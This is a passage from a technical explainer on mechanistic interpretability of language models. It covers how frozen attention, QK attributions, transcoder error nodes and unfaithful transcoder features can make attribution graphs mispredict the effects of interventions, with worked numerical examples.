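In the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" all have clear paths to the answer, "DAG", but "National" has almost no influence on it. This is a little odd, because the model has to account for the N already written after the opening bracket. Ameisen and colleagues hypothesise that "National" mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to.

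The interventions on this prompt support the routes from the other words. Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the features for saying its first letter. But these interventions kept attention frozen, so suppressing "National" the same way could not have revealed an effect on attention. The hypothesis remains a conjecture, and the near absence of "National" from the graph is poor evidence that the word doesn't matter. Ablating "National" with attention free would test the hypothesis fairly directly.

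The evidence is much better for induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong direct edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token to the "Sally" logit. This correctly shows that the model copied "Sally" from earlier in the prompt, but not why the attention heads read from that token rather than another.

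Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, broke down the scores of the heads that carry these edges. The "Sally" token scored higher because it was a name and, more specifically, the name of an aunt or uncle. They then scaled the "name of aunt/uncle" features on that token, but only inside the QK circuits of the selected heads. When they removed these features entirely, the model could no longer do induction on the prompt and predicted generic aunt names instead.

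This is the two-token example in a real model. The heads could still have carried the same content from "Sally", so a graph with frozen attention predicts no change. The experiment shows that these features affect the answer by changing attention.

An earlier step, which must give the "Sally" token the information that "Aunt" came before it, has less support. Kamath and colleagues traced this step to heads whose attention scores depend mostly on "first name" features on the query side and "title preceding name" features on the key side. They inferred this by decomposing the scores and describe no intervention to test it. They also left out the effect of word position, which would matter if the text mentioned several people with titles.

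The third prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". The graph for this prompt has a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", a direct path from the token "B" and features for saying "B". None of these explains how the model selected 1945. Ameisen and colleagues also found three "correct answer" features that were active on the right option, and interventions showed that these were crucial. They could only conjecture how the features led to "B". They mention that the model may instead tag each letter and its answer with a shared "binding ID", which would let the last position attend directly to the right letter.

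Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads tend to attend to options with active "correct answer" features, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. They tested this by suppressing these features on the key side of option B, and in some runs also adding them to A or C. They report that these experiments validated the mechanism. But they could not fully explain how the model computes the "correct answer" features, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

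Other research supports parts of this account. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) used activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another, to trace the choice of answer letter to the attention in a few middle layers. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) found that a simple linear classifier could often predict whether an option was correct from the model's activity at the line break after it. A "correct answer" feature should be at about that position, although the model does not necessarily use information that a classifier can read.

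The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues against treating such features as the general explanation. It tests Llama 3 models with the question before the options and with the options before the question. The second format is a problem for the feature account because each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so nothing on the option tokens can depend on the question. The post accepts that models might still use such features in specific cases, and that listing the heads with the largest direct effects gives an incomplete picture of the mechanism. The objection therefore limits how far the Haiku result generalises, but doesn't undermine it for a prompt in which the question came first.

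### Repeating an intervention with attention frozen and free

To test whether attention caused a failed prediction, an analyst can run the same intervention twice in the original model, once with every attention pattern frozen and once with the patterns recomputed. In the table above, the frozen run gives 1.64 and the recomputed run gives 0.5. The difference of −1.14 is the sum of the pattern and joint terms.

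In a complete model, the difference measures the total effect of letting attention respond, including every head whose pattern changed and everything in later layers that responded to those changes. A single comparison therefore doesn't identify the heads responsible. To find them, the analyst can free a few heads at a time while keeping the rest frozen.

If the run with frozen attention patterns matches the graph and the run with free patterns does not, the change in attention explains the contradiction. If the frozen run also disagrees with the graph, something else causes at least part of the disagreement, because the graph and the frozen run use the same patterns. A small difference between the two runs could mean that attention did not change, or that several heads changed and their effects cancelled out. Comparing the attention patterns would distinguish these cases.

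On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues had to steer roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get the full effect when the other heads' attention patterns were free to change. When they froze those patterns, steering fewer than half as many heads produced the same effect. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts to, but they left a detailed study of this for future work.

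So freezing attention can make an intervention look stronger than it would be in normal use, but in the two-token example it hid the effect entirely. An analyst can't assume in advance whether a frozen experiment overstates or understates the effect.

### Attributing attention scores to pairs of features

The frozen-versus-free comparison measures how much attention matters but doesn't explain why a head attends where it does. QK attributions, a method from Kamath and colleagues, address this by breaking each attention score into contributions from features.

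Ignoring a constant scaling factor, the score between a query position $q$ and a key position $k$ is $s_{qk} = x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k$, where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual stream vectors at the two positions and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream let us write each vector as a sum of features, a bias and an error:

$$x_q = \sum_i a_i^q\, d_i + b + \varepsilon_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j a_j^k\, d_j + b + \varepsilon_k$$

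Here $a$ is a feature's activation and $d$ its decoder vector. Multiplying out gives

$$s_{qk} = \sum_{i,j} a_i^q\, a_j^k \left(d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j\right) + \text{terms involving } b \text{ and } \varepsilon$$

Each term in the sum pairs one query-side feature with one key-side feature. If the model normalizes the vectors before computing the score, the features first go through a linear version of that normalization.

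The formula is bilinear, meaning linear in either side when the other is held fixed. Suppose the score of 2 in the earlier example consists of 1.5 from query feature Q paired with key feature K, and 0.5 from the query-side bias paired with K. Removing Q lowers the score to 0.5, and the target receives 1.49. Removing K from the scores lowers the score to 0, and the target receives 1.0. Removing both also lowers the score to 0. The separate reductions of 1.5 and 2 sum to more than the joint reduction of 2 because the 1.5 term needs both features, so removing either one eliminates it.

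A score usually has several such terms. For a version of the earlier prompt with "Aunt Mary Sue", "Mary" features on the query side interact with "token after 'Mary'" features on the key side, and "name of aunt/uncle" features on the two sides interact with each other. Features from one pair interact only weakly with features from the other. An intervention on one pair can therefore leave much of the score in place, even if an analyst has correctly identified that pair as a reason the model attends to "Sue".

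The scores also need to be linked to the graph. Kamath and colleagues do this with head loadings, which measure how much each head contributes to an edge. For a source feature $s$ at position $p_s$ and a target feature $t$ at position $p_t$, the loading of head $h$ is

$$a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^\top O_h V_h\, v_s\right) \cdot \text{attention}_h(p_s, p_t)$$

where $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the features' decoder vectors and $O_h V_h$ is the head's OV circuit. In a transcoder graph this would be hard to compute, because an edge can cross many layers and the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the distance. The new graphs therefore have features on the residual stream at every layer and connect only adjacent layers. The cost is that attributions through the MLPs are no longer linear, so they may be hard to interpret or hold only very close to the prompt studied.

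Haiku completes the French for "the opposite of 'small' is" with "grand". The original attribution graph had edges from "small" features to "large" features but didn't explain the reversal. Kamath and colleagues traced these edges to a limited set of heads. When they inhibited "opposite" features on the query side, the model became much less likely to answer "grand" and began to predict "petit" (small) and synonyms such as "faible". Inhibiting "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

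The other case is a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. When the stated colour is right, a set of "concordance heads" carries information from "banana" to the colour word, and their output leads to "Yes". When it is wrong, "discordance heads" carry the information instead, and their output leads to "No". Kamath and colleagues took the "yellow" prompt and, on the query side of both sets of heads, suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one. Attention from the colour word to "banana" fell in the concordance heads and rose in the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

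A frozen graph of the "yellow" prompt would miss much of this response. If a discordance head gives "banana" an attention weight near zero on that prompt, the head contributes almost nothing to any edge from "banana". The intervention then raises that weight, and the head carries information from "banana" along a path that was nearly inactive when the analyst built the graph.

The experiments also showed that changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took more steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, which is that several checks may have to succeed before the model treats an answer as correct, while one failure is enough to reject it.

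QK attributions explain an attention score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all other positions. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because something lowers the score of another name. The method computes scores everywhere, including negative contributions, but an analyst has to find the important inhibitory effects by hand. Many current models also use rotary positional embeddings, which change the query and key vectors according to their positions, so scores depend on information that isn't in the residual stream. Another drawback, which Ameisen and colleagues identified before the method was developed, is that the number of feature pairs grows quadratically. They also warned that one behaviour may be spread over many heads, in which case explaining each head separately could mislead.

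*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) addresses several of these problems with a method called ACC++, which uses the true nonlinear attention weight, accounts for competition between positions in the softmax, and handles rotary embeddings and attention biases. The paper applies ACC++ to indirect object identification, in which a model must work out, for example, that John gave a drink to Mary. It finds that the circuit changes systematically with the structure of the prompt in three language models. An attention mechanism that explains one prompt may therefore fail on another that looks like the same task.

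*Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) trains the model further so that its heads read from far fewer positions. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, this reduced the attention connections to less than 0.5% while preserving performance on pretraining data. The resulting circuits needed up to four times fewer heads and up to a hundred times fewer edges, which should make attention much easier to trace. But further training changes the model, so the new model's graphs don't explain why an intervention on the original failed.

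### Replacement models that include attention

A replacement model could also substitute sparse, more readable units for the attention layer, as it does for MLPs. In an early attempt described in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, researchers found some units that appeared to perform induction, but the results were "always somewhat messy". They thought the most likely reason was poorly optimised training.

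*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced a more developed version called Lorsa, short for low-rank sparse attention. Lorsa replaces an attention layer with many small heads, only a few of which are active at any position. Each head has a one-dimensional OV circuit, so it writes one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the head's activity. In this respect it resembles a transcoder feature, except that its activity depends on what it reads from other positions.

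The attention scores were harder to simplify. Performance fell significantly when the researchers gave the QK circuits fewer dimensions than the original heads had, so they kept the original number and made groups of Lorsa heads share QK weights. They also report that these circuits don't simply copy the original ones, so a Lorsa layer could reproduce an attention layer's output on ordinary text but attend differently when someone changes its input. Replacing the attention layer would then remove the error caused by freezing attention, but the difference in how the Lorsa layer attends would add a new error.

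OpenMOSS, a research team that works on sparse autoencoders, combined Lorsa with transcoders in February 2026, according to the release notes for its *Llamascopium* software package. The team calls the result a complete replacement model. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia could use this replacement model to generate graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model. The graphs have separate nodes for Lorsa heads, and selecting one shows the features that contributed most to its attention, individually and as query–key pairs.

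An analyst can use these lists to predict which features would move attention, something an ordinary graph doesn't allow. However, Lin and colleagues present the tool without intervention results, so it is unclear from their release whether graphs with Lorsa nodes predict the original model's responses better than graphs with frozen attention.

### Evidence that leaving out the softmax can help

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which following influence through the attention weights made an attribution method worse, unlike in the earlier examples.

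Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of methods that start with a model's output score and distribute it backwards through the layers until every input token has a share. One variant, CP-LRP, treats attention weights as constants and follows only the content being moved, much as an attribution graph does. Another, AttnLRP, also sends part of the score back through the softmax to the queries and keys. You et al. compared both with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when a single token is removed. They used BERT-base, an older text encoder, trained to classify sentiment in the SST and IMDB datasets.

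| Correlation with leave-one-out | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP (through the softmax) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP (attention held constant) | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Holding attention constant helped a lot on SST but made almost no difference on IMDB. On SST, most of the gain came from the later layers. Bypassing the softmax in only the last six layers gave a correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.29 for the first six. IMDB did not follow this pattern, and bypassing the softmax in only the last two layers lowered the correlation to 0.20.

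One explanation You and colleagues give is that AttnLRP relies on a linear approximation of the softmax. The two-token example shows how inaccurate such an approximation can be. At a weight of 0.88, the slope of the weight with respect to its score is $0.88 \times 0.12 = 0.105$. The two values differ by 4, so under the linear approximation, lowering the score by 2 would reduce the target's input by $0.105 \times 2 \times 4 = 0.84$. The true reduction is 1.52.

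Still, an estimate of 0.84 is closer to the truth than the frozen graph's estimate of 0, so linearization error alone doesn't explain why ignoring the softmax would be better. Part of the reason may be that removing a token takes away its content as well as its share of attention. In the example, removing the first token leaves the head reading only from the second, and the target's input falls from 2.52 to −1, a change of 3.52. With attention frozen, the first token's contribution is $0.88 \times 3 = 2.64$, which has the right sign and three quarters of the size. Leave-one-out tests can therefore favour a method that tracks content well, but they provide much less evidence about features that matter mainly by directing attention, such as "name of aunt/uncle".

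The comparison also changes more than the treatment of the softmax. AttnLRP splits the score equally whenever two quantities are multiplied, and You et al. show that this rule can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. In their test on a small image classifier, the attributions for two such networks correlated at only 0.79. Some of AttnLRP's disadvantage may come from this rule.

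The study provides evidence that a poor account of how attention changes can be worse than none, which is a reason to test QK-based predictions before relying on them. It does not show that attention stays fixed under interventions or that its changes are unimportant. The leave-one-out experiments let attention respond, and even the better method's correlation of 0.52 corresponds to only about 27% of the variance in the scores on SST. You et al. also tested whole input tokens in a sentiment classifier, not internal features in a model that generates text. Freezing attention may be a good approximation for many token interventions in a classifier and still fail badly for feature interventions in a generative model.

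## Influence carried by error nodes

Freezing attention in the original model removes one difference between it and the local replacement model, but interventions can still contradict the graph, partly because of the error nodes. The local replacement model holds each error constant, but in the original model the error is part of the MLP's output, so it changes when an intervention changes the MLP's input.

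### The term missing from the prediction

We can split an MLP's output into the transcoder's output and an error for any input $x$, not only the one on the prompt:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \text{TC}(x) + e(x)$$

After an intervention, the original model in effect recomputes both terms. The local replacement model recomputes $\text{TC}(x)$ but keeps the error at $e(x_0)$, its value on the unperturbed prompt. Differentiating the two outputs gives

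$$\underbrace{\frac{d\,\text{TC}}{dx} + \frac{de}{dx}}_{\text{original model}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\frac{d\,\text{TC}}{dx}}_{\text{local replacement model}}$$

The prediction therefore lacks the term $de/dx$. For an intervention that shifts the input by $\delta$, the missing amount is exactly $e(x_0+\delta) - e(x_0)$.

Suppose again that an MLP's output along some direction is 10 and the transcoder reproduces 8 of it. This time, an upstream ablation lowers the MLP's output to 4 and the transcoder's to 3.2.

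| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output in the original model | 10 | 4 | −6 |
| Transcoder output | 8 | 3.2 | −4.8 |
| Error in the original model | 2 | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| Output of the local replacement model | 10 | 5.2 | −4.8 |

The local replacement model still adds the original error of 2, so it predicts a fall of 4.8. The real fall is 6 because the error also falls by 1.2.

This transcoder reproduces 80% of the output both before and after the ablation. Its accuracy doesn't change, but the predicted effect is still 20% too small. If an effect had to pass through three such layers in a row, the prediction would be $0.8^3$, or 51%, of the real effect.

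The prediction's accuracy depends on how much the error changes under the intervention, not on how large it was on the prompt. An error that grows from 0.1 to 3 does a lot of harm to the prediction, while one that stays at 5 does none. A transcoder can even have no error on the prompt and still respond to changes in its input with the wrong slope.

### Two symptoms

When error nodes carry influence, ablating a feature that seems important in the graph can have little effect. Ameisen and colleagues intervene on a feature by changing its contribution to the MLP output while leaving that layer's error unchanged, so any information in the error survives the ablation.

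Suppose a signal that the prompt is about Texas has strength 10, with 8 coming from "Texas" features and 2 from the error node. A later MLP promotes "Austin" at full strength whenever the signal is above 1. The graph attributes 80% of the MLP's input to the features, so a linear reading predicts that ablating them will greatly weaken the promotion of "Austin". But ablation leaves a signal of 2, and the answer doesn't change. The prediction fails because the MLP responds nonlinearly. If it responded in proportion to the signal, the effect would fall by 80%, as predicted, and the result would surprise only an analyst who had overlooked the error node.

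The error doesn't always contain enough information to sustain a behaviour. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports ablations on tasks that a model has to infer from examples in its prompt. The researchers encoded the activation with a sparse autoencoder, set the selected features to zero, decoded the result and added the original reconstruction error back unchanged. Accuracy still fell in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder type. In one combination, ablating nine features lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating random sets of similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average.

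The second symptom is that intervening on one feature changes another, even though the graph has no path from the first to the second. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so no path can pass through one. In the original model, however, an upstream feature D can change an MLP's output in a way that the transcoder doesn't reproduce. Suppose ablating D lowers the MLP's output along some direction from 10 to 8.5, while the transcoder's output stays at 8. The error then falls from 2 to 0.5, and a later feature C that reads this direction with a weight of 1 falls by 1.5. Even before pruning, the graph has an edge from the error node to C but none from D to the error node.

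With constrained patching, this can happen only if the MLP comes after the patching range, because an MLP inside the range can't respond. Extending the range past that MLP should therefore remove the effect. Even if it does, that wouldn't prove the error was responsible, since a previously inactive feature in the same MLP could have switched on and carried the effect to C.

### Why a feature that flips the answer may not be the route

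Large interventions can hide the role of the error node. Suppose a feature contributes 0.5 along some direction, an error node contributes 4 along the same direction, and the model's answer changes if their sum drops below 1. Ablating the feature leaves 4, so the answer stays the same. Multiplying the feature by −8 instead makes its contribution −4, so the sum is 0 and the answer changes.

The second experiment shows that the feature's decoder direction affects the answer, but not that the model normally relies on the feature, which supplied only 11% of the sum. The feature may be active on the same inputs as a mechanism the transcoder never learned, and its decoder vector may point partly in the same direction as that mechanism's output. An analyst who looked only at the feature's activations and the steering result would find both consistent with the feature being the route.

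Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values, not just to zero, before the output changed meaningfully. They suspect that their experiments capture the mechanisms incompletely even when the features play the roles that the graph gives them. The need for a large steering factor could therefore mean that the main route runs through the error node, but it doesn't prove this. In this example, the full graph would help because it shows an edge of 4 from the error node alongside the feature's edge of 0.5, but a simplified diagram of supernodes usually omits the error nodes.

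### How much of a graph the errors account for

Ameisen and colleagues' largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with about 11.5% for the 18-layer model. If these are squared errors, like the training loss, the error vector is typically nearly half as long as the MLP output in Haiku and about a third as long in the 18-layer model. These are averages, so the error on a particular prompt can be much larger.

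Two scores measure how much errors matter within a graph. Der and colleagues define completeness as the share of a node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, averaged over all nodes and weighted by each node's influence on the logit. They define replacement as the share of paths from tokens to logits that run entirely through features. It can also be computed by tracing influence backwards from the logit until each path reaches a token or an error node, then taking the fraction that ends at a token.

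Suppose a logit gets 80% of its input from feature C, C gets 80% from feature B, and B gets 80% from a token, with the other 20% at each step coming from an error node. Every node's input is 80% explained, so completeness is 0.8. But only $0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.51$ of the influence can be traced back to the token, so the replacement score is 0.51.

The same arithmetic helps to explain a comparison between the two kinds of transcoder. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report these scores:

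| | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two graphs have nearly equal completeness. If errors were spread evenly along a chain, these scores would imply a chain of about 2.2 steps for the cross-layer graph and 4.0 for the per-layer graph. These lengths are close to the average path lengths of 2.3 and 3.7 on a different prompt, the capital-city analogy. Most of the cross-layer transcoder's advantage here therefore seems to come from having fewer steps at which an error can enter, rather than from explaining each step better.

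Pruning also lowers the scores, because the nodes an analyst removes count as errors. The score of a pruned graph therefore reflects both what the transcoder missed and what the analyst removed. In a graph for another acronym, the default pruning setting kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness of 0.70, while a lighter setting kept 236 nodes and gave 0.87.

### Why a high score doesn't guarantee correct predictions

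Both scores measure how much the errors contribute on the unperturbed prompt, but a prediction's accuracy depends on how much the intervention changes them. For example, a transcoder might reproduce 9.9 of an output of 10, so that errors supply only 1% of it. If an intervention lowers the true output to 4 and the transcoder's output to 7, the graph predicts a fall of 2.9, but the real fall is 6. Conversely, a graph with a low score can predict an intervention's effect correctly if the intervention doesn't change the errors.

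The scores are also averages over a whole graph, while an intervention tests particular paths. A graph can have a completeness of 0.9 even though the feature an analyst cares about gets most of its input from an error node. Because the graph uses frozen attention patterns, neither score is lower when the important step is computing where to attend.

These scores don't always track other measures of quality. Lindsey and colleagues tested skip transcoders, which add a linear connection from the MLP's input to the transcoder's output. On GPT-2, these reconstructed the MLP output better than ordinary per-layer transcoders at the same sparsity but did not get better replacement scores. They suspect that the linear connection passes on errors from earlier layers. They were also surprised that training the whole replacement model further brought its predictions closer to the original model's without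 improving the replacement score. In Der and colleagues' experiments, the nested autoencoder reconstructed individual tokens slightly worse than the token-level one (an error of 0.167 against 0.162), but its features did better on the graph scores than token-level features averaged over a turn.

A low score is still a useful warning. In the clearest case from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a request for an office macro that searches for passwords. Most words in the request have scrambled letters and random capitals. The graph has refusal-related features at the start of the reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph doesn't show where the refusal came from.

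Ameisen and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the text is very unlike the transcoder's training data. They describe no intervention on the prompt, so this example shows a missing explanation rather than a failed prediction. But a prediction could fail if an analyst changed something upstream that affected how the model reads the scrambled words. The refusal features might respond strongly, and the graph would have almost no paths to predict that response. Lindsey and colleagues found that in many graphs, error nodes are so prevalent that the important circuits can't be traced, so the problem isn't confined to odd-looking prompts.

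### What happens when someone edits a fact

*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) shows what happens to a graph when a model computes something its transcoder never learned. Friedman and Song used MEMIT, which makes small edits to MLP weights to change a model's answer to a factual question. One edit made Gemma-2 2B place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They compared the graphs from before and after each edit, both built with the same CLT, which was trained on the unedited model.

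Over 20 trials with one edit each, the replacement score on the edited prompt fell by a median of about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. The drop also appeared on paraphrases of the edited fact, but neither score moved much on prompts about other subjects. Friedman and Song think the gap between the two scores suggests that the error nodes hold what the CLT can no longer model.

The replacement score should fall more than the completeness score because errors compound along a path, but this accounts for less than half of its drop. After a single edit, the scores were about 0.47 for replacement and 0.85 for completeness, so before it they were roughly 0.77 and 0.91. If errors were spread evenly, those earlier scores would correspond to a chain of about 2.8 steps. Lowering completeness to 0.85 on such a chain would lower the replacement score only to about 0.64. The remaining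 drop suggests that the new errors are concentrated at a few points shared by many paths. Errors there have little effect on an average over all nodes but block a large part of the influence.

The way MEMIT works makes this plausible. It changed the MLPs of layers 3 to 10, and its effect is concentrated at the last token of the subject, through which information about the Eiffel Tower has to pass. At layer 3, the MLP's input is the same before and after the edit, so the CLT's reconstruction is the same too, and everything the edit adds to the output must go into the error node. In later layers, the explanation is less certain because features can respond to the change. Friedman and Song call the explanation an inference from two aggregate scores.

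More edits made the graphs worse, but most of the decline came early. With 10 facts edited into one model, the replacement score was 0.36, and it stayed near 0.35 up to 1,000 facts. Completeness fell only from 0.85 to 0.82. Training the CLT further on the edited model did not restore the scores, but this was a weak test because Friedman and Song stopped training once the CLT performed as well on general text as it had with the unedited model. In every trial with a single edit, that happened at the first check, after 100 steps.

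The experiment also found features that may only correlate with influence passing through the error nodes. One feature in layer 7 ranked among the most changed in 12 of 25 edits, although the edited facts were unrelated and its activations had no interpretable meaning. It was active on the subject, within the layers that MEMIT had changed. Friedman and Song suggest that it tracks the edit's effect on the activations rather than the fact. An analyst who saw only the Eiffel Tower graph could easily have mistaken it for part of the model's knowledge about Rome.

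These results show that an important part of a computation can move into the error nodes while completeness hardly changes. They don't measure how often interventions fail because of errors, since editing weights is different from changing a feature's activity.

### What dictionary errors consist of

Early work on sparse autoencoders found that their errors are not random noise, which would probably matter little because most random directions have little effect on a model's output. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, replaced activations with their reconstructions and compared the effect with that of replacing them with random points at the same distance from the original activations. The reconstructions changed the next-token predictions more at every layer, with roughly 2 to 4.5 times the increase in KL divergence and loss. Replacing an activation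 with its reconstruction deletes the error, so these errors contained something that the model used.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a linear function of the activation could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its squared length. Larger autoencoders mostly had large errors on the same text as smaller ones, which suggests that a bigger dictionary would reduce the errors on a difficult prompt, but they would still be large relative to those on other prompts.

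The part of the error that a linear function could not predict seems to differ in kind from the rest. When the researchers trained new autoencoders on each part, the one trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed it less well and learned less interpretable features. They proposed that some of the nonlinear part is "introduced error", which the autoencoder itself creates, rather than features it has yet to learn.

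The balance between linear and nonlinear error depends on the autoencoder's training data. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared autoencoders trained on clinical text with general-purpose ones for Gemma-2 9B. The clinical autoencoders left a smaller error, and a larger share of it was nonlinear. The general-purpose ones left more linear structure that their dictionaries could in principle have learned. An analyst who studies a narrow set of prompts may therefore remove some of the error by training a dictionary on similar text, but not the parts that are hardest to learn.

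These studies used autoencoders, and it is not yet known whether transcoder errors have the same structure. If they do, the linear part would matter a good deal. The error can be written as $e(x) = Lx + n(x)$, where $L$ is a fixed matrix and $n$ is the nonlinear remainder. An intervention that shifts the input by $\delta$ then changes the error by $L\delta$ plus the change in $n$. A local replacement model that included $L$ could predict the $L\delta$ term. Skip transcoders include a linear term of this kind. They haven't improved replacement scores, but those scores don't measure whether skip transcoders predict interventions better.

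### Testing whether an error carries the effect

An analyst can ablate an error by replacing the MLP's output with the transcoder's reconstruction at one layer and position, which in the first example means using 8 instead of 10. If the model's answer changes, the error may have been carrying something important. But any change of that size might disturb the model, so the analyst also needs to run Gurnee's control, a random change of the same length. Removing every error at once is less informative because it produces the full replacement model, which often gives different answers from the original.

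Replacing the error with its value from another prompt tests what information the error carries. For example, one prompt could be "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" and the other the same sentence with "Oakland", for which the right answer is Sacramento. The analyst runs the Dallas prompt and, at chosen layers and positions, replaces the transcoder's output, the error, or both with their values from the Oakland prompt. If those locations carry all the information about the state, the possible results are as follows.

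| Taken from the Oakland prompt | Only features carry the state | Only the error carries it | Either one is enough for "Austin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder output | Sacramento | Austin | Austin |
| Error | Austin | Sacramento | Austin |
| Both | Sacramento | Sacramento | Sacramento |

The last column shows the first symptom again. Ablating the features does little because the error still supports the answer. The swap is less disruptive than an ablation because it inserts an error that the model produced. But the Oakland error belongs with the Oakland reconstruction, and combining it with the Dallas reconstruction can produce an output that no prompt would.

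Neither test uses the intervention that failed, so a positive result shows that the error matters but not that it caused this particular failure. For that, the analyst can run the failed intervention again and record the error at each later MLP before and after. With attention and normalization frozen, the direct effect of these changes on a target feature's input is

$$\Delta h_t^{\text{error}} = \sum_{n} w_{n \to t} \cdot \big[e_n(x_0+\delta) - e_n(x_0)\big]$$

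where the sum runs over the error nodes and $w_{n \to t}$ is the fixed linear map from each one to the target. The graph already uses these maps to calculate the edges that leave its error nodes. If the result matches the gap between the predicted and measured change in the target's input, the changing errors explain the contradiction at that feature. If the result is close to zero, the analyst also has to check the features in between, because a changed error can alter one of them first and reach the target through it.

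## Transcoders that reach the right output by a different computation

Even a graph with no error nodes can make wrong predictions. Suppose an MLP computes $y = x$, and the training data contains only $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. A transcoder feature that computes $\text{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ also gives 0 and 1 on those inputs, so its error is zero. But at $x = 1$ its slope is 2 instead of 1. If an intervention lowers $x$ from 1 to 0.8, the MLP's output falls to 0.8 and the transcoder's falls to 0.6.

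Training compares the transcoder with the MLP only at the activations in its data, so the two can match at those points and still have different slopes. Ameisen and colleagues warn that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with zero error on its training distribution could still have learned a fundamentally different function, and could have large errors on other inputs. Interventions tend to produce inputs outside that distribution, because an ablation may put the model in a state that no text produces. Ameisen and colleagues hope that broad training data and the requirement to match every layer's MLP output, not just the model's final output, limit the problem.

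*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) connects the problem to the switch from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. An autoencoder's features only describe what the activations contain, whereas a transcoder replaces a computation and can do so by a different mechanism from the model's, even if all its features are readable and its errors are small.

### A feature that memorizes one input

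Olah's toy model is a single layer that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs. Two ReLU neurons per input do this exactly:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

In the training data, each input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data finds almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made 5% of the data copies of a single point $p$, which has 1 in its first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that adds

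$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output. This "datapoint feature" responds to $p$ and writes $p$. The ordinary features for the first three inputs also rotated slightly, so that they no longer responded to $p$.

The original layer has no special mechanism for $p$, so the transcoder has memorized something that the model did not. Olah notes that language models very likely do memorize some text, and a faithful transcoder should then have features like this one. An analyst therefore can't tell from a memorization feature alone whether the model or the transcoder did the memorizing.

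The datapoint feature forms because the sparsity penalty favors using one active feature on $p$ over the three that the ordinary solution needs. Olah found that the product of the sparsity penalty and the frequency of $p$ controls whether datapoint features appear. A rough calculation agrees, since the transcoder uses two fewer active features each time $p$ occurs, which lowers the loss in proportion to the penalty.

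With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the datapoint feature computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and produces the right output on $p$ by itself.

| First three outputs | Original layer | Datapoint feature |
|---|---|---|
| On $p$ | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| After lowering $x_1$ to 0.5 | 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

The graph predicts that lowering the first input will halve all three outputs, but in the original layer only the first output changes. Other transcoder features might activate and offset part of this discrepancy, but a graph built on $p$ has no nodes for them. It also has no error node, because the reconstruction of $p$ is exact.

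Ablating the datapoint feature wouldn't expose the problem, because subtracting $p$ from the output would set all three outputs to zero by construction. An analyst could expose it by changing one input and checking the outputs that should not depend on it.

### Training a transcoder to match slopes

Olah compared the two layers by their Jacobians. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes, in which row $i$ and column $j$ give the rate at which output $i$ changes with input $j$. For the first three inputs and outputs at $p$, the Jacobians in the example are

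$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

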